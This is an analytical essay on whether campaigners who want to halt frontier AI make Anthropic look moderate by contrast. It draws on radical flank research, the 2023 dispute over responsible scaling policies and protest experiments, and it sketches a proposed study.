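# Radical Opposition and the Reputation of the Most Cautious AI Developer

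## The cautious developer, its radical opponents and the radical flank effect

Some campaigners want every company to stop building more powerful AI. One argument is that their opposition unintentionally helps the developer with the strongest reputation for safety, without helping their own movement, because that developer looks moderate and reasonable next to people who demand a halt.

The cautious developer is currently Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. The argument draws on the radical flank effect, which sociologists developed to explain how militants in a social movement affect the success of its moderates.

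### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. The cautious developer is whichever of these companies has the strongest public reputation for safety. A company can hold that position without deserving it, and can lose it to a rival.

Anthropic has had a reputation as the most cautious AI developer more or less since its founding. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and set up Anthropic in 2021 as an "AI safety and research company". They have had to explain ever since why people who think AI could be catastrophic should build it. They answer that safety researchers need access to advanced models, because some serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety techniques work only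 on large models. They also argue that a company at the frontier can win customers and recruits by adopting a safeguard, and so push competitors to adopt it too. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

The usual example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. It is harder to say whether they did so because of Anthropic, since the British government was also pressing the companies to publish safety policies that autumn. Critics in the AI safety community (the loose network of researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophic AI) say that Anthropic's founders sped up the race they meant to make safer.

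Anthropic claims to be what economists who model activism call a self-regulating firm, one that limits its own harm beyond what the law or profit requires. The race to the top needs such a firm's caution to be noticed, because otherwise rivals face no pressure to match it. But a prominent reputation for caution also brings staff, money and political influence, which can make a company harder to restrain. This entrenchment is the main reason to care whether protesters are improving Anthropic's image.

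### Who the opponents are

Rejectionists are people and groups who oppose all frontier AI development, including Anthropic's. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, expressed their view of the cautious developer in Transformer's late-2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* He said that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", although all the companies are running the same race. Moderate campaigners also work outside the companies, but they seek regulation or safeguards rather than a halt. Rejectionists also want more than the people inside and outside the industry who favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

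Radical aims (demands for far-reaching change) are distinct from radical tactics (disruptive, unlawful or violent means), and a group may have either without the other. The main organisations opposing frontier AI differ much more in their tactics than in their aims.

PauseAI has a radical aim and lawful tactics. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it has grown into a network of local groups that hold mostly small demonstrations. It calls for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. Elmore told the reporter Sharon Goldman that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Its supporters also dislike the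 label "anti-AI", and many describe themselves as technology enthusiasts who object to one kind of AI.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after PauseAI rejected them because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. Elmore says she "kicked them out". UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens Stop AI's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups that relied on disruption. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group is also openly hostile to the rest of the AI safety world. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference to call the chair of the trust that helps to govern Anthropic a murderer. Stop AI has since said it removed both founders in 2025. Reichstadter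 has kept protesting, and Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) reports that police arrested him again outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut in November 2026.

ControlAI, also dating from 2023, holds no demonstrations. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up, and it runs advertising campaigns and lobbies politicians for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to Transformer, its most notable success is a statement on extinction risk signed by members of both houses of the British Parliament. Gabriel Alfour, who originated its lobbying plan, thinks that most policymakers have never heard the case. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026), he faults other policy organisations for worrying about respectability instead of telling them. A ban on superintelligence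 is narrower on paper than a halt to all frontier AI, but it would still bind Anthropic, so ControlAI belongs among its radical opponents.

The oldest of the four is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI spent most of its life doing technical research on how to make advanced AI safe. It then concluded that this work would not be finished in time and began advocating an international agreement to halt the race. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, set out the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI pursues this very radical aim by conventional means, including books, briefings and draft treaties.

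The radical opponents' tactics are mild compared with what they believe is coming. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), written on the tenth day of a young man's hunger strike outside Anthropic, describes a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures.

### What radicals do to moderates

In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman used the term "radical flank" for revolutionary groups in the women's movement that could make other feminist organisations look respectable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines later coined "radical flank effect" for the effect that any movement's radicals have on how its moderates fare. The effect is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose.

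Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, link the two outcomes to two effects that psychologists have long studied. A contrast effect makes an actor look more moderate next to a more extreme one. An association effect, which psychologists call assimilation, makes an actor look more extreme because people group the two together. Suppose a legislator sees protesters chained to a company's doors and then meets a campaigner who wants mandatory safety tests. The legislator might find the campaigner sensible by comparison (contrast) or see the campaigner as another of the protesters (association).

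The AI groups have already been associated with threats and violence by individuals. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat from someone with links to Stop AI. Stop AI had warned the authorities and the companies about the man, and PauseAI US announced that it had never worked with Stop AI. The following April somebody tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server and had briefly joined Stop AI's forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Goldman still found Elmore answering questions about him in Washington, where she had gone for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and Elmore felt "smeared". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, thinks the link is fair because talk of imminent extinction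 can radicalise anxious young followers even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping advocates of a pause together with people who want to destroy technology by force.

The writer Anton Leicht had already raised the same worry about the wider field. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he warned that popular campaigning exposes reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

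Radicals can also help a moderate in ways other than making it look reasonable by comparison. They may draw attention to an issue, which benefits every group working on it, or create a crisis that officials settle by giving the moderates part of what they ask. The argument about Anthropic is specifically about contrast, so showing that the company prospered while protests grew would not establish it.

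In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines ties the word "radical" to the legitimacy that outside audiences grant to a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics, and audiences change their minds. When Elmore began organising, AI safety experts around her in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible. Three years later, she writes in *Overton window shift amnesia* that the idea is "zooming through the Overton window", the range of policies people consider open to serious discussion. De Simone says a pause is already broadly popular with Americans. If he is right, the demand for a halt may do little to make Anthropic look moderate to the general public, and any contrast would have to come from the blockades and hunger strikes.

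### Haines and the civil rights money

Haines made the first systematic study of the radical flank effect, in a 1984 article on the funding of US civil rights groups from 1957 to 1970 and in a 1988 book. Haines used donations to test the common view that black militants had provoked a white backlash that hurt the mainstream organisations. If militancy harmed the moderates, their outside support should have shrunk as the militants became more vocal.

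He ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical. The National Urban League was the most moderate, followed by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) were the most radical. He collected figures on each organisation's "exogenous income", his term for money from outside individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, social and fraternal groups, and government.

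The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 onwards. The movement's total income climbed steeply in the 1960s, but the income of SNCC and CORE fell after 1965, around the time both embraced Black Power. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He thought they had also helped the moderates win legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and the laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League.

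The figures are evidence against a backlash, at least among donors, but 46 percent of the income data is estimated or missing, as Morgan (1990) points out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book. Much of the gap arose because King's organisation and CORE would not disclose their full accounts, so the rise in the moderates' income is better documented than the decline in the radicals'. Morgan also objects that Haines credits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making the moderates acceptable but leaves both out of the income analysis.

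Complete accounts would not have settled the matter, because two things can rise together without one causing the other. Televised police violence, the March on Washington and several federal laws came in the same years, and any of them could have led people to donate. Foundations also had their own preferences. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes how the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favoured established organisations in education and the law. The income figures would look the same whether the militants frightened Ford into that preference or Ford would have spent its money that way regardless.

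A moderate group's success may even cause radicalism, rather than result from it. Simpson and colleagues note that a group may turn to radical tactics as a last resort because a moderate rival is winning the public's attention. To rule this out, researchers have to control who hears about the radicals, as Simpson and colleagues later did in survey experiments.

### A company in the moderates' place

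Haines describes the moderates in his theory as "typically social movement organizations". Anthropic is instead one of the businesses that the rejectionists want to stop.

That changes what a positive effect would mean for the radicals. SNCC and the NAACP disagreed over methods and, increasingly, over goals, but both were fighting segregation, so SNCC could lose donors to the NAACP and still see the Voting Rights Act pass. Stop AI gains nothing comparable when Anthropic wins goodwill, because the company spends its money on building more frontier models. The rejectionists would benefit only if Anthropic used its standing to win rules that bind the whole industry, or if their opposition amounted to constraint, meaning that it made the company do something costly that it would not otherwise have done.

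A company can also look moderate by comparison with less careful competitors. When BP acknowledged in 1997 that human-caused climate change was a problem, it looked moderate largely because Exxon was still denying it, and the contrast did not require protesters. Anthropic may likewise owe its image to less careful competitors, and the rejectionists may be adding very little.

A contrast with Stop AI could help moderate campaigners as easily as it helps Anthropic. A forum essay, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety*, criticises company chiefs for taking the role that independent advocates should play. In the comments, one reader suggests that the public discounts the danger of extinction because it hears about it mostly from executives who conspicuously never say "shut it down". Another replies that many policies lie between a moratorium on data centres and cheering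 for the leading companies. Moderate campaigners are the natural advocates for those policies.

Much depends on how an audience groups these actors. People who group Anthropic with Stop AI, because both fear AI, might judge the company more kindly by contrast or more harshly by association. People who see Anthropic as another technology company, like OpenAI and Google, may never compare it with the protesters.

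## Splitting the argument into claims that can be checked

The argument that radical opposition helps Anthropic holds only if all five of the claims below are true. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for support for the whole argument.

1. Audiences compare the company with rejectionists. This fails if people who explain their opinion of Anthropic talk about OpenAI, or about how well Claude works, and have never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI.

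2. The comparison makes the company look more moderate. An experimenter could tell a random half of the participants about the rejectionists and then ask everyone to rate the company. The claim is in trouble if both halves give the same ratings, or if the half that heard about the rejectionists finds the company more extreme (an association effect).

3. The company collects the benefit, and moderate campaigners do not. The same experiment could include a group that wants mandatory safety tests. If that group's ratings rise as much as Anthropic's, the rejectionists are also helping people who want to regulate the company.

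4. The benefit turns into staff, money or influence. People can think better of a company and do nothing about it. It would count against this claim if job applications, sales, investment and access to officials were no higher than they would have been without the rejectionists.

5. These gains entrench the company more than the opposition constrains it. A costly concession that the company made because of the opposition would count against this, if it outweighed the gains. Recruits and concessions have no common unit, so anyone testing the claim should say beforehand which concessions would be large enough.

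Suppose an engineer has job offers from Anthropic and from a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. On her way to Anthropic's offices, she passes a hunger striker who wants the company to stop. If the argument is right, she compares the company with the striker, decides the company is the sensible one, prefers it to the non-profit, and takes the job. Her work would then strengthen the company more than the strike weakens it.

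The conclusion depends on every step. If the engineer would have taken the job anyway for the salary, the strike didn't help the company recruit her. If the striker makes the non-profit look like the sensible choice, the company loses a recruit. And if the engineer joins because of the strike, as the argument predicts, but the strike also leads two others to turn down their offers, the company ends up with fewer staff than it would have had otherwise.

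The argument needs all five claims to hold, so it is less likely to be right than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Rejectionists could still do harm if the argument failed, for instance by making moderate campaigners look extreme.

Nobody seems to have published all five claims as a single argument. This version combines parts that different people have put forward, and some of those parts support less than they seem to. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin says that dozens of people who help make Anthropic's models more capable would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation helps it attract staff. But those people might prefer Anthropic to its rivals even if there were no rejectionists.

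### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling

The comparison between Anthropic and people who want a halt goes back at least to autumn 2023, when the AI safety community argued over responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. These policies commit a company to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models. In September ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, argued for such policies in general. The first advantage it listed was that they offered "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who seek measures like moratoriums and people who think it is too early to worry. The two sides would not have to agree on how dangerous AI will become, because developers would test for specific dangerous capabilities and pause if they found them.

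Dario Amodei used a similar picture on the Logan Bartlett podcast of 6 October 2023, about 50 minutes in, while explaining Anthropic's policy. A reader posted a transcription under Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Amodei described one extreme as building and releasing the technology as fast as possible. The other extreme, for which he had "some sympathy", was to find it very frightening, and the "most extreme version" of that was to stop building, indefinitely or for a set period. He concluded, "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

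The word "either" matters because Amodei was rejecting both extremes. The people who want to build as fast as possible could alone have made him look moderate, as Exxon did for BP. Later retellings have also made the remark sound stronger. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, published in June 2026, says he called a pause "the opposite" of Anthropic's policy, but in the transcription he used "opposite" to describe how far apart the two extremes are.

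On 24 October, Leahy and Alfour (2023) attacked the whole framing in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, and Alfour wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) should stop, yet publicly endorsed responsible scaling because it seemed more feasible. Leahy and Alfour called this lying for personal gain. They cited Amodei's remark and ARC's "middle ground" as examples of a framing they had met "over and over again". They said the companies were using this framing against them, and that people kept telling them they were a minority even within AI safety.

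This resembles the argument about radical flanks, but the harm is different. Leahy and Alfour complained that the moderates were making them look extreme, not that they were making the moderates look reasonable. They wanted more people to call openly for a stop, until the demand no longer sounded extreme. Someone worried that rejectionists make Anthropic look reasonable might instead want them to be quieter. Leahy and Alfour give better evidence of what Amodei and ARC said than of what listeners concluded. Their account of their own meetings is some evidence that the framing worked, but they have a stake in the dispute.

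At the time, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Alfour also posted the essay, wrote that there was "something to be said for" the radical flank effect and that the pair were providing "a somewhat radical flank". The reader meant this in their favour and did not ask whether Anthropic might also benefit.

### The replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called the essay "quite misleading and unnecessarily adversarial". He doubted that the people it accused held the belief it attributed to them, since many of them thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk of catastrophe below 10 percent. He also argued that calling a proposal a pragmatic middle ground does not imply that there are no better options. Joe Collman, another commenter, answered that ARC's wording still suggested that a pause was not sensible or even worth arguing about. Greenblatt partly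 conceded the point and said ARC should have noted that its conclusion was not obvious.

Eric Neyman, who worked with the researcher Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, objected to the accusation of bad faith, which he thought made honest discussion almost impossible. He also described a truck that ControlAI had hired to circle London's Parliament Square. The truck had the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control" on the back and a screen that showed Christiano giving his estimates of the chance of disaster.

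A commenter called 307th thought that Leahy and Alfour had misjudged who was helping whom. Without OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would have led the field, and their chiefs might have dismissed the danger as science fiction. Company heads who admit the danger make campaigners easier to believe. Another reader replied that the models themselves had alarmed people, and would have done so whoever built them. If 307th is right, any account of how the rejectionists help Anthropic should also include the help they get from it.

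Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its scaling policy, wrote that he would press a magic button that stopped AI progress for 50 years, but he thought a generic pause would be bad government policy. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he had called advocacy for a pause "great" because it built public support for regulation, but complained that its proponents rarely said what would end the pause. A scaling policy could name the conditions for stopping and for starting again. Anthropic has since loosened its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Hubinger thus credited the rejectionists with building support for regulation, which is a different benefit from making Anthropic look moderate.

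Leahy and Alfour had accused Christiano of "the loudest silence". Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), published around the same time, that very good scaling policies, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, but that a lasting, enforced global pause that included computing hardware would reduce it further. He thought such a pause would be costly and politically difficult, and did not want it to be the only option. He did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation, and he conceded that "responsible" might be the wrong name if it gave people a false sense of security.

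Holden Karnofsky made the fullest case for a middle position. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He said that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. But many people thought the dangers were remote, manageable, or less important than keeping the United States ahead. They would not join a coalition for an immediate pause, though they might agree to pause if tests found particular dangers. He was also unsure whether a partial pause would do any good, because development might move to other countries or surge once the pause ended. He admitted that governments might mistake company policies for sufficient protection, and wrote that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter.

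One reader told Karnofsky that words like "compromise" and "middle ground" imply that meeting halfway is sensible, which it may not be if one side's work might kill everybody. Karnofsky replied that being a compromise counts in a proposal's favour but doesn't settle the matter.

His defence gives a rival explanation for the appeal of the middle position. Responsible scaling may gain support because people with different beliefs can accept the same conditions, even if none of them has heard of a campaign for a moratorium. To distinguish this from a contrast effect, a researcher would have to test whether support for scaling policies changes when people learn about the rejectionists.

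ARC Evals changed its wording two days after Leahy and Alfour's essay. The revised version, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), replaces the heading "A pragmatic middle ground" with "Broad appeal" and adds a sentence that rules out using the policies as a substitute for regulation. A footnote explains that readers had worried about giving the impression that ARC considered scaling policies a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate pause that could work globally. Criticism had some effect, although Leahy and Alfour were not the only critics. But the revision required little of ARC and did not bind Anthropic, so it is not an example of constraint. ARC also kept recommending the policies both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who were not yet worried.

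### Doom marketing and safety-washing

Critics of Anthropic make two other complaints that are easy to confuse with the argument about contrast. One is "doom marketing", the charge that the company's warnings advertise how powerful its products are. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes it as "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". In 2023, a commenter on Leahy and Alfour explained why people suspected this. Amodei had implied in a podcast that the chance of catastrophe was between 10 and 25 percent, yet his company was taking money from Google and Amazon to build more advanced models. This seemed inconsistent to many people, and marketing was one way to explain it.

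Doom marketing does not need protesters, since any frightening claims that persuade a bank to buy a model would do so without a hunger strike outside. The two arguments also conflict, because a more alarming warning works better as advertising but makes the company harder to tell apart from PauseAI. Anthropic had this problem in June 2026, when it wrote that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. The title of the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) links the company with the campaigners' demand. According to ControlAI, news outlets around the world also reported that Anthropic was urging a global pause, which it was not.

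The other complaint is safety-washing, which means using talk about safety to hide unsafe conduct. In *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed"), Elmore argues that a self-proclaimed "good guy" protects all the AI companies, because many people feel unable to oppose an industry that is not entirely bad. In her account, Anthropic's claims about itself benefit the whole industry, whereas in the contrast argument, opposition from people like her mainly benefits Anthropic. Elmore concludes that campaigners should not spare Anthropic, while the contrast argument is a reason not to attack the company more.

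ControlAI makes a similar charge, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of showing concern to worried audiences and optimism to investors, and comparing them with tobacco companies. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* defended Anthropic, arguing that it is reasonable to be excited about AI's benefits and also want to reduce its dangers. The reader attributed the lack of firm commitments to uncertainty and competition.

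Deciding between them would require comparing what Anthropic promises with what it does. That comparison cannot settle whether the rejectionists are helping Anthropic, because the company could gain from the contrast with Stop AI, or fail to, whether or not it keeps its promises.

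## Testing whether radicals make others look moderate

The claim that rejectionists make Anthropic look more moderate is the easiest of the five to test by experiment. Researchers have tested similar claims about radicals in campaigns on animal rights, climate change and fracking, but apparently not on AI.

### Radical tactics and radical aims

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement, one of them moderate. The researchers gave every participant the same description of the moderate group and varied the description of the other group.

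The experiment on animal rights had 1,116 participants. About half read about a group that wanted better conditions on factory farms, and the rest read about a group that wanted people to stop eating animals. Separately, the researchers varied whether the group's tactics were peaceful or radical. The peaceful version held marches and teach-ins. The radical version blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. All participants then read about People Against Cruelty to Animals, an invented group that sings and makes speeches outside factory farms. Participants rated how radical this group seemed, how much they identified with it and how much they supported it.

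The climate experiment had 1,656 participants, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. Depending on the condition, a group called Climate Action Today wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It also either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The moderate group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments and educated the public.

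Radical tactics by the other group raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 on the seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on the 100-point scale in the climate experiment. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the gain by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. This gives a Cohen's *d* of about 0.14 in both experiments, which is a small effect. If you randomly picked one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had read about peaceful ones, the first would support the moderates more about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the tactics made no difference.

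Simpson and colleagues explain the gain in three steps. The moderate group looks less radical next to a group that throws stones (its tactics scored 14.9 instead of 19.1 in the climate experiment). Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with a group that seems reasonable, and this leads them to support it. The statistics fit this account, but the researchers only measured how radical the group seemed and how much people identified with it, without changing either directly. Some participants may therefore have identified with the group because they already supported it.

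The radical group's aims mattered much less. Average support for Global Warming Warning was about 71 whether Climate Action Today wanted to end fossil fuels in one year or phase them out over 15. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims made people identify slightly more with the moderate group but did not reliably increase their support for it. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which groups write to make themselves look good.

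Part of the difference may come from how the researchers wrote the descriptions. In the climate experiment, participants rated the peaceful and radical tactics 46 points apart, but the moderate and radical aims only 26 points apart. A more extreme demand might have had more effect. In the animal rights experiment, however, the radical aims reduced support for the radical group about twice as much as its radical tactics did, and the moderate group still did not clearly benefit from the comparison. The climate data are also consistent with a small effect of aims, up to a *d* of roughly 0.1.

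In both experiments, everyone read about another group, peaceful or not, just before reading about the moderate one. The results therefore show what happens when an existing group turns radical, but not what happens when a new group appears. Reading the two descriptions so close together also makes people more likely to contrast the groups. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that people who hear about the groups with more time in between might blend them together instead.

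### A British and an American experiment

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea in *The Radical Flank* before Simpson and colleagues published. Their participants read an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third one was violent and the other peaceful.

In the British experiment, 485 participants read an article about a university that planned to serve less environmentally friendly food at its events. The peaceful group, PlanetVeg, held a demonstration and emailed staff and students. The violent group, SuperGreens, harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. Participants supported PlanetVeg more when the article paired it with SuperGreens than with another peaceful group (*d* = 0.50). The comparison did not clearly reduce support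 for SuperGreens.

The American experiment had 455 participants and concerned a campaign against fracking. The peaceful group's gain was too small to distinguish from chance (*d* = 0.16), but people supported the violent group less when it appeared next to a peaceful group than next to another violent one (*d* = 0.54).

The American result, 0.16, is almost exactly what Simpson and colleagues found, and the British figure is the unusual one. With about 150 people reading each version, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 or more, so it could easily miss one of 0.16.

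Dasch and colleagues suggest that the groups' history may have made a difference. The American article said that the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past. A shared past gives readers a reason to hold the violence against the moderates too. If that is right, Anthropic may avoid being associated with Stop AI more easily than PauseAI, which shares some history with Stop AI.

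The figures also fit poorly with the first step in the chain that Simpson and colleagues describe. American readers found the peaceful group about equally extreme whether or not a violent one appeared beside it. British readers found PlanetVeg slightly more extreme next to SuperGreens (2.32 against 2.08 on a seven-point scale), although they supported it more. Another row of the same table doesn't match the article's text, so the British figure may be unreliable. Still, people may support a group more because the alternative is worse, without thinking the group is more moderate.

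### The M25 blockade and a larger French experiment

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest, knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey people before and after. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second. Between the two surveys, support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) later reported these results in a journal. Brent Simpson worked on both this study and the earlier experiments, so it is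 not a fully independent check on them.

The survey studied a real protest with a representative sample, but it did not randomly assign who heard about the blockade. COP27, the United Nations climate summit, took place at the same time. Social Change Lab points out that if the summit were responsible, one might expect growing awareness of Just Stop Oil to be associated with support for climate policies, but it was associated only with support for Friends of the Earth. Still, people who followed environmental news more closely that fortnight could have learned more about both organisations.

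Even if the link between awareness and support for Friends of the Earth were entirely causal, it would explain only about a third of the rise in support. A one-point rise in awareness went with a 0.09-point rise in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so the blockade would explain about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

The strongest evidence against the effect comes from *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which reports an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The experiment compared four kinds of protest (a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure) with a control condition. The extreme protests had no detectable benefit for a more moderate climate group. They also reduced support for the group behind them, willingness to join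 the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

A small sample is unlikely to explain this result. If the researchers divided people equally among the five conditions, each condition had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of *d* = 0.14 more than 90% of the time. The French participants may have blamed the whole movement for the radicals' tactics, which could have cancelled any benefit to the moderates from the contrast. Radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause in France, but not in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

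### How radicals can lose support while moderates gain it

Radicals themselves usually lose support when they use extreme tactics. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found this in all six of its experiments, which covered movements as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Its examples of extreme protest included blocking highways and vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, people who disliked the protest also supported the movement's central cause less. The dilemma, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary, is that the same tactics can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

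This is compatible with a positive radical flank effect, because some people who rejected the radicals could still have felt closer to the moderates. Willer and Feinberg worked on both sets of experiments, and in the later ones, with Simpson, they again found that radicals lost support by using radical tactics.

Evidence on how radical protest affects the wider cause is less consistent. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. In both experiments they supported the blockaders less, but in the British one the blockade made them more concerned about climate change and more willing to act. In a German survey experiment, Joly found that people disliked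 obstructive climate protests, but the protests did not significantly change support for the activists' goals.

A blockade can damage the group that carries it out, slightly help a moderate group and leave public opinion of the cause unchanged. The results conflict only where researchers measured the same thing, as with the French moderates who gained nothing. Together, they suggest that a moderate group's gain is often small, sometimes absent and only occasionally large.

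### What the results imply for Anthropic

PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI have radical aims but pursue them lawfully, so their closest match in the climate experiment is the version of Climate Action Today that marched peacefully to end fossil fuels within a year. Support for Global Warming Warning was 70.2 points among people who read that version and 68.4 among people who read about a group with moderate aims and peaceful tactics. With about 400 people in each set, chance could easily explain the difference.

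If the same holds for AI, most rejectionists do little to make Anthropic look moderate, and any contrast comes mainly from Stop AI and the hunger strikers. Even their tactics are milder than those in the experiments, in which activists threw stones, burned cars or harassed people. The M25 blockade is more like Stop AI's blocking of doors, but the evidence from it is weaker.

Radical aims may matter more when people judge policies instead of groups. Six survey experiments on American politics tested this by adding an extreme proposal to the options people considered. The extra proposal made milder proposals on the same side look more centrist and increased support for them, even without any mention of a blockade or protest group.

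Calls for a global halt could therefore make mandatory safety tests look like a compromise. That would help whoever the public credits with the idea of such tests, whether Anthropic or moderate campaigners. The participants also rated proposals that sat on the same side of a familiar political scale. Many people have no comparable scale for AI policy, so they might not see mandatory tests as a milder version of a halt.

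None of these studies measured what people thought of a company. Cathy Rogers, who worked on the M25 study, told Transformer that AI safety campaigners might learn from the climate movement's variety of tactics. But that study measured support for Friends of the Earth, which shares many of Just Stop Oil's goals. A closer parallel to Anthropic would be an oil company such as BP.

The difference matters for whether contrast with radicals leads to support. Participants identified with activists who seemed reasonable, and Dasch and colleagues asked how similar participants felt to "the protesters". People may find a large technology company reasonable without feeling that they have much in common with it. They could still trust it more or want to work there, but the experiments didn't test that route to support.

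Rejectionists also accuse Anthropic of endangering everyone, whereas Stop Fracking, the violent group in the American experiment, made no such accusation against the moderate group beside it. Readers of a story about a blockade at Anthropic's offices learn the protesters' complaint as well as how they behaved. The complaint may lower the company's reputation by more than the contrast with the protesters raises it. Simpson and colleagues call for research on whether flank effects occur outside social movements, though their example is factions within a political party.

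Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how AI protesters affect the reputation of a company or a moderate campaign group. Recent experiments on AI have studied other questions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. It found a line of argument for safety guardrails that appealed across these groups, but it tested messages rather than protesters. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy on their knowledge of AI and automation and the economic effects they expected.

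### An experiment on AI protest

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could assign participants at random to read one of three short news articles:

- **No group.** The article describes the possible dangers of advanced AI but mentions no campaigners.
- **Lawful rejectionists.** The article describes the same dangers and adds a group that wants all frontier AI development to stop. The group marches and collects signatures.
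- **Disruptive rejectionists.** The group has the same name and the same demand, but it blocks the entrances to AI companies' offices.

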